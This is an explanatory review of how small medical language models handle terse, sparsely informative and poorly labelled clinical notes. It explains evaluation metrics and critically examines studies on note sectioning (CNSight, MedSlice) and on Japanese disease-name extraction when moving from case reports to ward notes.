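# Small medical language models on sparse, unstructured and poorly labelled clinical notes: how reliable they are and how to test them

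## Clinical notes, small language models and how they are scored

Small medical language models read or write clinical text and can run on a hospital's own computers. "Small" has no fixed limit, but it commonly means roughly 100 million to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are mainly used on the free text in patient records. Such unstructured text makes up about 80% of the data in electronic health records, according to figures cited in *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing* (Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues, 2024). A hospital may want to search this text for patients with a complication, or copy facts from it into a cancer registry. Doing this by hand is slow, and different readers extract different things, as *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* points out.

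Much of this text consists of progress notes, the short entries staff add to a record during a hospital stay. Here is an invented one from a surgical ward, with a translation.

| As written | In plain English |
|---|---|
| 72F, hx HTN, RA. POD2 R THR | A woman of 72 with a history of high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis, on the second day after a right total hip replacement |
| SOB o/n, no CP | Short of breath overnight, no chest pain |
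| BP 98/60 HR 112 sat 91 RA | Blood pressure 98/60 mmHg, heart rate 112 beats a minute, oxygen saturation 91% while breathing room air |
| K 3.1 repl, Hb 84 | Potassium 3.1 mmol/L, and someone has given her more; haemoglobin 84 g/L |
| ?PE, CTPA today | Possible pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs); CT scan of the lung arteries today |
| enox to Rx dose if +ve, d/w ortho | If the scan shows a clot, raise enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to treatment dose; discuss with the orthopaedic surgeons |

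### Why such notes are hard for a machine

The note contains no complete sentences. "RA" means rheumatoid arthritis in the first line and room air in the third, and only the neighbouring words show which. In cardiology it can also mean right atrium. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 19 studies, collects several such cases. "MS" may be morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis. Clinicians short of time rarely write out the long form first, as a journal article would, and they coin many short forms used only in their own hospital. Human readers can't resolve some ambiguities either. The "d/w" in the last line could equally mean "discussed with", in which case the conversation with the surgeons has already happened.

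Real clinical notes can be terse. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, Elvas and Carvalho (2026) counted about 37 characters per line in 20 reports from Portugal's largest public hospital. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy* (2026) found that abbreviations and missing units cause most of the errors when models read vital signs, while the order of the readings and the punctuation between them have little effect. Physicians' notes also pack laboratory values into strings of symbols, which can break a model's output when it has to follow a fixed format. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found this problem less often in discharge summaries, which have regular headings and lists. Shorthand does not explain all the errors, however. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision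 Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) found that the model they tested consistently had trouble with wordier passages of advice to patients, even though the drug and problem entries were more telegraphic.

A second difficulty is that each note contains little information. A registry form might have fields for smoking, weight and allergies, and this note would fill none of them. The note explicitly rules out chest pain but doesn't mention leg swelling, which matters when a doctor suspects a clot. Either the patient had no swelling or nobody looked, so a program that enters "no" is inventing a fact. Among 226 studies of cancer notes, *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* counted 14 that reported incomplete records as a problem. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only studies that mentioned it.

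Labels are also scarce. A label is the answer attached to a note or phrase, such as "this note mentions a clot" or "these five letters name a drug", and it can come from a person, a program or the hospital record. Expert labels are slow to produce. For *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, eleven medical graduates spent three months marking abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries, under 4% of the 29,895 in the full extract.

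The labels may also be inconsistent or wrong. One annotator may count "?PE" (possible pulmonary embolism) as a diagnosis while another does not, and both choices are defensible. *CNSight* (2025) reports that human annotators often choose "ambiguous" when given isolated sentences from notes. Labels taken from billing codes bring other errors, because a code for pulmonary embolism may stay in the record after a clear scan. The labels researchers choose to score a model against are called the reference standard, and where a label is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

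### How a small model learns and answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It splits a rare word into several tokens. BioBERT (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), for example, receives "Immunoglobulin" as seven tokens: I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul, in. The model has to learn from context that this sequence refers to one protein.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of unlabelled text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the correct tokens more probable. The correct tokens are already in the text, so this stage needs no annotators. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, and it uses far less text. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) assembled 53.5 billion tokens for pretraining,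 then fine-tuned and tested their model on labelled collections, one of which contains sections from 364 notes. Fine-tuning also takes less computation. Lee and colleagues needed up to 23 days on eight data-centre processors to pretrain BioBERT, but less than an hour on a single 12 GB graphics card to fine-tune it for some tasks.

A hospital can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A zero-shot prompt gives only instructions, such as "List every drug in this note". A few-shot prompt also includes a handful of worked examples.

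A model's design determines what it can do with a prompt. An encoder, such as BERT, processes the whole text at once, using the words on both sides of each token, and labels each token or the whole note. That suits entity recognition, which means marking the words that name a disease, a drug, a person or another chosen category. A fine-tuned encoder should mark "enox" in the example as a drug. It might miss the word or mark it as a disease, but it could not return a drug that is not in the note.

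A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the tokens before it. The same model can therefore list drugs, summarise a stay or answer a question without new labels. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* describes both encoders fine-tuned on labelled notes and a generative model of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral family that classified the same kind of note from a task description alone. Because a generative model writes free text, it is prone to hallucination, which is a statement in the output that the source does not support. Both designs are prone to omission, the loss of a relevant fact. Sounack and colleagues argue that the popularity of generative models has led people to use them for labelling work that encoders would do better.

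### From BioBERT to MedGemma

Google released BERT in 2018, after pretraining it on Wikipedia and books. A year later, Lee and colleagues made BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on abstracts and articles from medical journals. BioBERT was an early domain-specific model, meaning one trained further, or from scratch, on biomedical or clinical text. Ward notes, unlike journal articles, often lack grammar and correct spelling. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) therefore continued pretraining on about 2 million hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. This took 17 or 18 days on one graphics card.

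The resulting model, ClinicalBERT, had mixed scores. On a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, plain BERT got 77.6% right, BioBERT 80.8%, and BioBERT with the extra training on notes 82.7%. On one task of finding names and other identifying details, the version built directly on BERT scored 91.5 out of 100, against 93.9 for BERT itself. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training data, because MIMIC-III replaces names with placeholders and so gave the model hardly any examples of patient names. This is a first example of the gap between in-domain testing, on the same kind of text as in training, and out-of-domain testing, on another kind.

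Later encoders were smaller or accepted longer texts. Rohanian and colleagues trained compact clinical encoders of 15 to 65 million parameters, some by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. They report scores comparable to the larger models'. BioClinical ModernBERT, which has versions of 150 and 396 million parameters, accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with 512 for many earlier encoders, so it can process a whole note. Sounack and colleagues stress that its clinical training text comes from 20 datasets in several countries, but by their own token counts, about 98% of that text comes from MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, both from the same Boston hospital.

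Small generative medical models followed. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced Google's MedGemma, which builds on the company's general-purpose Gemma 3 models and handles images as well as text. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new version with 4 billion parameters, which Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* calls "small enough to run offline". Between versions, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 89.6% on questions about synthetic patient records, a type of record Google had added to the training data. The gain barely carried over to unfamiliar material. On EHRNoteQA, a set of 962 questions about hospital records that was not used in the model's development, accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 80.4%. Qwen3 VL, a general model of the same size with no medical specialisation, reached 90.6% on EHRNoteQA, and Google's far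 larger Gemini 3 Pro reached 95.0%. Whether medical pretraining is worthwhile is disputed. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for it, using models trained on one health system's own notes.

### Why hospitals choose small models

Data protection is the main obstacle to hospitals renting Gemini, the model they would choose on the EHRNoteQA scores alone. Sending notes to an outside service requires institutional review, contractual safeguards and compliance with privacy law, according to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models at Lausanne University Hospital, where the rules barred external services from processing patient data.

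Keeping a model in-house does not remove every privacy risk. Language models can memorise pieces of their training text, and *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) warns that an attacker can sometimes extract them word for word by querying the model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes and then shares it with a neighbouring hospital may therefore be sharing patient details too. A "local" model may also run on rented hardware. For *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, an English health trust ran a 27-billion-parameter model inside its own secure environment, but on a machine rented in Microsoft's cloud.

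Local models are small because of hardware limits. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up 16 GB of memory for a model with 8 billion of them and 140 GB for one with 70 billion, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, can cut this to about a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. Larger models also tend to be slower. On notes cut to 512 tokens, *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) measured 4.4 GB and 13 milliseconds per note for a 1-billion-parameter model, against 8.5 GB and 36 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter one. Modest hardware can be enough for a narrow task. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on a 24 GB consumer card matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts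 from radiology reports.

Cost is a weaker argument for running models locally than it first appears. *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* prices a complete workstation at about 7,600 Swiss francs, or 8,300 US dollars, most of it for the graphics card. Its models took between 41 and 108 seconds per mammography report. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* puts the hosted model GPT-4o at 1.5 cents a note and lists local models as free, leaving out the cost of the hardware. At GPT-4o's price, the workstation would pay for itself after about 550,000 notes, which would take about nine months of continuous running at 44 seconds each. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different texts and tasks, and it leaves out electricity and staff. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an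 On-Premise Large Language Model*, on a German university hospital that served 322 users from its own hardware, lists system engineering and energy among the burdens.

A better reason than privacy for using a local model is that it stays the same. The owner of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time, and the hospital can then learn little about the new version from tests it ran on the old one. The *MedGemma Technical Report* lists the need for a frozen model first among the reasons to prefer MedGemma to Gemini.

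### How to score a model

Suppose that a model searches 10,000 notes for a finding that 200 of them, or 2%, really contain.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 90% (180 of 200). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 95% (9,310 of 9,800). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. Despite high sensitivity and specificity, precision here is only 27% (180 of 670), so a nurse who follows up every flag will find no true case in almost three out of four flagged charts.

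The cause is prevalence, the share of notes that contain the finding. Five per cent of 9,800 healthy notes is a larger number than 90% of 200 sick ones. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 82% if a fifth of the notes contained the finding, and 95% if half of them did. Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, so a hospital that reads "95% precision" in a paper should check how common the finding was in the test set. Accuracy can make a model look worse than it is. When 2% of notes contain the finding, this model classifies 94.9% of notes correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

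F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which stays close to the lower of the two. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which here is 360 ÷ 870, or 41%. When a model looks for several findings, the overall score depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a second finding is present in 4,000 of the notes, and the model makes 3,600 correct flags, 400 false ones and 400 misses, for an F1 of 90%. The macro average gives each finding equal weight and comes to 66%. The micro average pools the counts first and comes to 85%, because most of the counts come from the common finding. Reporting only the micro average can therefore hide a complete failure on rare diseases.

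Many models give a score rather than a yes or no, and the hospital flags notes that score above a threshold it chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%. Jiang and colleagues use AUROC for predictions such as readmission to hospital. If the model in the table gave only yes or no, it would rank such a pair correctly 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95) and tie 14% of the time, for an AUROC of 92.5%. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a model can have an AUROC above 90% and a precision of 27%.

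Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, and researchers use it mostly to compare annotators. If the rows of the table are one annotator and the columns are another, the two agree on 94.9% of notes. But two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they read, and with these totals they would agree on 91.6% of notes by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (94.9 − 91.6) ÷ (100 − 91.6), which gives about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. The labels therefore seem less dependable than the 94.9% agreement suggests.

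In entity recognition, almost any stretch of text is a non-entity, so a count of true negatives is not useful. Researchers therefore report precision, recall and F1, which do not need one. They must also decide what counts as a match. If the reference standard marks "R THR" and the model marks "THR", strict scoring records both a false positive and a false negative. Elgaar and Amiri found that recall rose to 71% when they accepted overlapping phrases, and concluded that many apparent errors were disagreements about where a phrase ends.

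Elvas and Carvalho scored their Portuguese notes using both exact and looser matching. An oncology specialist had marked 149 entities in the 20 reports. MediAlbertina, an encoder for Portuguese clinical text, returned 302 entities, of which 68 matched exactly, for a precision of 23%, a recall of 46% and an F1 of 30%. Looser matching raised the F1 to 43%. Four general Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, prompted with two worked examples, reached an F1 of 10 to 12% even with looser matching, mostly because they missed entities. On a laptop without a separate graphics card, the encoder finished in 79 seconds, while the Llama models took between half an hour and two hours. The comparison was uneven because MediAlbertina had already been fine-tuned for entity recognition and the Llama models had not, so the gap reflects training at least as much as design. The scores are also imprecise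 because there were only 20 reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the encoder's exact-match F1 runs from 24 to 42%.

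## Finding the sections and sentences of 1,000 hospital notes

Software usually has to split a note into sections and sentences before it can search for a drug or a symptom. The same word can mean different things in different sections. "Pneumonia" under family history refers to a relative's illness, but under assessment it probably refers to the patient's. Many programs also use sentence boundaries to decide which words belong together. Mistakes in splitting the note carry over into later steps.

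Take the line "denies CP SOB fever 101 at home". A doctor would probably read it as no chest pain, no shortness of breath, and a fever of 101 °F (38.3 °C) at home. A program can go wrong at four steps:

1. It looks for the end of the sentence and finds no full stop. The writer may have pressed Enter after "SOB", but software that tidies text often deletes line breaks.
2. It splits the line into tokens. If the model converts its input to lower case, as some versions of BERT do, "SOB" becomes identical to the verb "sob".
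3. It interprets the abbreviations. "CP" can also mean cerebral palsy.
4. It works out what the patient denies. A simple rule applies "denies" to everything up to the end of the sentence, which here includes the fever.

The program then records that the patient had no fever, so a search for possible infections misses this patient. A reader could infer from the temperature that the patient probably did have a fever, since people rarely give a temperature for a fever they deny having. The rule can't make this inference because it looks only for "denies" and a full stop.

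### Where a sentence ends

Sentences in clinical notes often end without punctuation. *Recurrent Deep Network Models for Clinical NLP Tasks* (Knoll, Lindemann and colleagues, 2019) used 1,701 notes in which two annotators had marked every sentence, heading and list item. A quarter of these units had no closing punctuation in notes from MIMIC-III, compared with 54% in notes from Fairview Health Services, another American provider. Punctuation varies between hospitals as well as between doctors, and a network trained on the MIMIC-III notes found sentence starts at Fairview with an F1 of 89.5%, against 95.6% for the same network trained on Fairview's own notes. The network trained on MIMIC-III had a recall of 97% but a precision of 83%, so its main error was splitting sentences that should have stayed whole.

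In German notes, full stops are often an unreliable guide to where sentences end because they also mark abbreviations. Kreuzthaler and Schulz (2015), in *Detection of sentence boundaries and abbreviations in clinical narratives*, give an example that begins "St.p. TE eines exulz. sek.knot.SSM", which describes the removal of a melanoma. None of its five full stops ends a sentence. Later in the same line, the full stop in "Tumordurchm." (tumour diameter) both marks an abbreviation and ends the sentence. Their classifier used clues such as word length and medical dictionaries, and reached an F1 of 95% for abbreviations and 94% for sentence endings. All the text came from one dermatology department, so these scores may not hold elsewhere.

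### Rare words, abbreviations and typing errors

A vocabulary built from general text splits medical words into pieces that mean little. In *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020), BERT's vocabulary splits "paracetamol" into para, ce, tam and ol, and "choledocholithiasis", a stone in the bile duct, into seven pieces. A vocabulary learned from medical text keeps "paracetamol" whole and splits the longer word into "choledoch" and "olithiasis". About 13% of the words in a medical sample stayed whole in the medical vocabulary but were split in the general one.

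A medical vocabulary does not solve typing errors. *TokSuite* (2025), which tested general text, found that vocabularies of whole words tend to be more vulnerable to them, because one wrong letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A model with its own token for "paracetamol" may have trouble with "paracetmol". El Boukkouri and colleagues built each word from its letters instead of from word pieces. Their model scored less than 1 point higher than a matching BERT on clean text, but about 5 points higher when they misspelled 40% of the words in a test set. It took twice as long to pretrain. Adding misspellings to the training data made both models more robust.

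Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, tested ClinicalBERT and two other clinical models on altered sentences. One change per example lowered scores by between 4 and 9 points on average, depending on the model and task. Replacing phrases with standard abbreviations cut ClinicalBERT's accuracy at judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another from 82.4% to 75.2%, which is surprising for a model pretrained on hospital notes. Ten people with medical training judged that 87% of a sample with typing errors, abbreviations and similar changes kept its meaning. Moradi and colleagues chose how many errors to insert, so their results do not show how much accuracy a model loses at the error rate of a real ward.

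In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), typing errors reduced performance in English among the least, and reduced it more in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. English results are therefore likely to be optimistic for a hospital that writes in another language. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) warns that in an older collection of clinical abbreviations, the surrounding text can reveal the answer. Its replacement, MedLingo, uses abbreviations from 3,317 MIMIC-IV discharge notes and presents them with little context, as a terse note would.

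### What a "no" applies to

One way to work out which words "denies" or "no" applies to is to use a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. In *Parsing clinical text*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015) tested three parsers on 1,025 sentences from progress notes. The best scored 70.3% before retraining on clinical text and 73.7% after it. For an X-ray with "no signs of infiltrate and scant pulmonary congestion", they counted it as an error that the parser applied "no signs" only to the infiltrate. But the parser's reading is at least as plausible, and the error may well be in the reference standard, because "scant congestion" normally means a little congestion and a radiologist would be unlikely to report the absence of a little.

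Rules that search for negating words work without full parsing, but according to *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, early versions handled unusual grammar and negation that crosses sentences poorly. Language models also have trouble with negation. When Moradi and colleagues paired a note of mild aortic stenosis with "Echo did not show narrowing of the aorta", ClinicalBERT missed the contradiction.

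Fine-tuning helps models handle negation. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a 2025 study in German emergency medicine, compared a fine-tuned German encoder with two zero-shot models (the entity recogniser GLiNER and a generative model from Mistral). Only the encoder handled negation reliably, though it had an advantage because the other two had not been trained on the task. Reliability was essential because the software discards every symptom it considers negated, so wrongly treating a symptom as negated, as with the fever, deletes a real symptom.

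### The CNSight comparison

For *CNSight*, a team at the University of Southern California tested eight systems on 1,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, divided into 17,487 labelled segments. In the segment task, a system receives one segment and names its section, such as "allergies" or "discharge diagnosis". In the free-text task, it receives the whole note and must find where each section begins. Only an exact match with the reference boundary counts.

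The simplest systems were logistic regression (a basic statistical classifier) and MedSpaCy (a rule-based toolkit). GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku are hosted models, and the other three are 7-billion-parameter models that a hospital could run itself. All figures are percentages.

| System | Free text: F1 | Free text: precision | Free text: recall | Segments: F1 | Segments: precision | Segments: recall | Average F1 |
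|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSpaCy | 88.3 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.9 | 87.8 | 50.2 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.8 | 87.3 | 46.6 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 79.4 | 69.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.4 | 87.3 | 37.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 30.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 47.8 | 82.9 | 33.6 | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 62.2 |
| MedAlpaca-7B | 38.6 | 83.0 | 25.2 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 |
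| Meditron-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Logistic regression | not tested | not tested | not tested | 74.3 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 74.3 |

In the table, MedSpaCy leads GPT-5-mini by 24 points on free text and by 11 on average. This contradicts the abstract, which says that hosted models perform best overall and that lightweight baselines "falter" on free text. The paper's conclusion also describes MedSpaCy as strong on free text. A hospital that read only the abstract could pay for the weaker tool.

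On free text, the hosted models' weakness is that they leave boundaries out. GPT-5-mini's precision was 88%, and misplaced boundaries would have lowered precision as well as recall, so it never proposed most of the boundaries it missed. In an average note with 17 or 18 segments, it found about nine boundaries and MedSpaCy found about 14 or 15.

### Why the rule-based tool won

MedSpaCy finds sections by matching headings against a list, which may need a lot of manual work. In *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, for example, developers had to map headings as different as "Active Problem List:" and "Secondary Diagnoses and Co-morbidities" to the same category for notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

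The *CNSight* notes were much tidier. They came from *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of discharge summaries from a single hospital. Aali and colleagues had standardised the headings as capitals between angle brackets and had removed line breaks, stray symbols and every note without a "Sex" section. *CNSight* does not specify whether its free-text notes kept those brackets. If they did, finding a section took little more than finding the brackets. Either way, software had produced the labels by matching headings, which is also how MedSpaCy works.

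The segments that *CNSight* calls sentences are mostly whole sections. Notes have an average of 17.5 segments, close to the 15 headings before the summary in the sample note from the collection's source paper, *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* (2024). *CNSight* therefore hardly tests the sentence-level problems in text such as "denies CP SOB fever 101 at home".

### Whether small models really fail at this

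The table is weak evidence against small models. Its three small models date from 2023 and the hosted models from 2025, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of age. One of the three, LLaMA-2-7B, is a general model, although *CNSight* groups it with the domain-specific ones. It beat both medical models and Claude 4.5 Haiku on free text.

The length of the notes may have hurt the small models' performance. Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, and the notes in the source collection average 2,267. If a model had to copy out the whole note with its sections marked, an average note and its answer would together exceed that limit. *CNSight* does not describe the answer format, so this is a guess.

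Meditron-7B scored exactly zero for placing boundaries correctly, which is also suspicious. The model may have been unable to do the task, or it may have answered in a format the scoring program could not read. The paper includes neither the prompts nor any sample output. Rerunning the model with software that forces a valid format would help to show which happened.

*CNSight* also reports a variance test (F = 2.45, p = 0.18) and concludes that the differences between models are not statistically significant, but it does not explain how it grouped the scores. Seven systems did both tasks, and grouping their 14 scores by system gives F = 5.7 and p of about 0.02. Neither result means much, because the test treats the gap between a system's two scores as random noise, even though the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring method. A better test would compare the systems note by note. Even a tenth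 of the notes contains about 1,700 segments, so chance is unlikely to explain a 24-point lead.

### The same tool on messier notes

The ranking reversed on less tidy notes. In *MedSlice*, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2025) looked for the recent clinical history section and the assessment and plan section in 1,147 oncology progress notes. Headings alone did not identify these sections, because annotators had to include history that a doctor had typed without a heading and exclude text copied from earlier notes. Two nurse practitioners annotated the notes, and the text they marked overlapped by 80% or less in 125 of the 653 notes that both had read.

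| System | Recent history: F1 | Assessment and plan: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MedSpaCy | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 78% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before fine-tuning | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 81% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 53% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 89% | 94% |

Fine-tuning used 487 notes from a breast cancer centre and took an hour for the largest model on one data-centre graphics card. The test notes came from two other cancer centres at the same institution. On 50 notes from another institution, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached 82% and 87%. Davis and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o, so their result does not show that the small model is better in general. They also scored text overlap rather than exact boundaries, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in *CNSight*. Still, the difference in scoring alone can't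 explain a drop from 88% to about 20% for MedSpaCy.

Davis and colleagues kept the output short by having the model write only the first and last five words of each section. A program then searched the note for the closest match. This limits what a model can invent but does not eliminate it. Among the low-scoring results they examined, 14 sections had an end phrase that did not match the note. More often, the model started or stopped in the wrong place. For example, one plan was to see the patient in a year, or sooner if a heart scan or symptoms showed a problem. The model's version ended at "worsening cardiac function on" and left out the symptoms.

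Fine-tuned models label sections less accurately when the specialty and the set of sections both change. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) trained encoders on notes from MIMIC-III and tested them on 100 obstetric notes, in which "A/P", "A&P" and "A:P:" could all head the same section. The encoders' weighted F1, an average that gives common sections more weight, fell from 76–79% on MIMIC-III to 47–66% on the obstetric notes. Llama 3.1 8B, with no fine-tuning, scored 52% on MIMIC-III but 74% on the obstetric notes, higher than every encoder. Llama had an advantage, though, because its prompt listed the 30 possible obstetric labels, while the encoders had learned a different set of 51.

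Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size, but Mistral invented section names more often, although the prompt listed the permitted ones. It did so for 22% of lines in MIMIC-III and 18% in the obstetric notes, compared with 4% and 2% for Llama. Karacan and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace each invented name with a permitted one. On the obstetric notes, this raised Mistral's macro F1 from 4% to 37% but lowered its weighted F1 from 52% to 49%. Most of the apparent gain came from removing the invented names, which the macro average had counted as extra sections with scores of zero.

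### Fragments that belong nowhere

Some lines have no correct section. *CNSight* gave isolated lines from raw notes to non-expert annotators and compared their labels with those of the automated systems. On the most ambiguous lines, mostly stray headings and demographic details, the annotators chose "OTHER" in 189 of 387 answers (49%, although the paper reports 66%). The automated systems never chose it. Logistic regression labelled 108 of 129 such lines "allergies", one version of MedSpaCy labelled 120 of them "family history", and GPT-5 chose "allergies" for 45 of the 57 it labelled.

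The list of permitted answers may explain much of this difference, which *CNSight* attributes to human flexibility and machine rigidity. A classifier can return only labels that occur in its training data, and the paper does not establish that "OTHER" was among them or that the hosted models' prompts offered it. Either way, a program that has to choose a section for every line may file a patient's age and sex under allergies, where the next program may look for drugs the patient cannot take.

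## Trained on case reports, tested on the notes of ten physicians

A hospital with no labelled notes can fine-tune a model on published text. Case reports, the journal articles in which doctors describe a single patient, are an obvious choice because many are public and they name many diseases. But unlike ward notes, they are edited and written in full sentences. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy Japanese models lose when they move from case reports to ward notes.

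### One hundred notes on ten cases

Privacy rules make real notes hard to obtain, so Shimizu and colleagues had notes written for the study. They chose ten cases in the style of medical board exams, including appendicitis, lung cancer and a heart attack. Ten physicians from different institutions each rewrote all ten cases as progress notes in their usual style, producing 100 notes with 1,094 sentences. Since every physician covered the same cases, a difference between a model's scores on two physicians' notes can't come from the patients' illnesses.

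The physicians used different words for the same facts. In the notes on a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the English abbreviation "SAH" appears 14 times and the most common Japanese spelling appears five times.

The published text was a public collection of 148 case reports with 1,898 sentences. The task was to mark disease names, which in this study included symptoms such as abdominal pain. Shimizu and colleagues fine-tuned two models for it:

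- A BERT pretrained on general Japanese text labels each token as the beginning of a disease name, the inside of one, or neither.
- A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and extra training in Japanese copies out the sentence and puts tags around each disease name.

They also prompted GPT-4o, and the same Llama model without fine-tuning, with the annotation guidelines and either one labelled example or none. They tested each fine-tuned model on a held-back fifth of the collection it had learned from and on all of the other collection. They counted only exact matches as correct.

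| F1 (%) | Trained on reports, tested on reports | Trained on reports, tested on notes | Trained on notes, tested on notes | Trained on notes, tested on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 53.4 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o, no example | 49.5 | 47.7 | 42.0 | 50.8 |

When trained on case reports and tested on notes, BERT lost 13.9 points and Llama lost 8.6. In the reverse direction, BERT lost 24.2 points and Llama lost 14.7. Even so, fine-tuning on a different kind of text from the test set worked better than prompting. GPT-4o with one example reached only 49.9% on the notes, and Llama without fine-tuning reached 30.5%.

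The apparently larger losses in the reverse direction combine the effect of training with the difficulty of the test text. When the test text was kept the same, a mismatch with the training text lowered each model's score by about the same amount in both directions. On the notes, BERT scored 19.9 points higher when trained on notes than when trained on reports. On the reports, it scored 18.2 points higher when trained on reports than when trained on notes. For Llama, the two differences were 12.1 and 11.2 points.

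The in-domain scores on notes are probably too high. Each case has ten versions, and Shimizu and colleagues do not mention keeping them together when they divided the notes into training and test sets. With a random split, most of the other versions of a test case would have been in the training set. A model could then have learned "uterine fibroids", which occurs 20 times in the notes on one case, and found it again in the test set.

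The scores also depend on which notes are in the test. GPT-4o, prompted without an example and trained on neither collection, scored 47.7% on all 100 notes but 42.0% on the fifth held back for testing, a difference of almost 6 points due only to the choice of notes. Among the models trained on notes, Llama's 2-point lead over BERT is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Its 10-point lead after training on case reports is stronger evidence, because that test used all 100 notes.

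### Why BERT made more mistakes

The two models found similar shares of the disease names in the physicians' notes. BERT's sensitivity was 70.7% and Llama's was 68.9%. But only 51.8% of the phrases BERT marked were correct, compared with 70.8% for Llama. For every 100 disease names in the notes, BERT marked about 66 wrong phrases and Llama about 28. Shimizu and colleagues don't report sensitivity or precision for the tests on case reports, so it is unclear how much of BERT's drop in performance came from lower precision.

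They do give examples of BERT's errors, translated here from the Japanese:

| Text in the note | BERT marked | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor markers also decreased gradually | "tumor markers" and "decrease" | nothing |
| Therefore, with regard to platelets | "platelets" | nothing |
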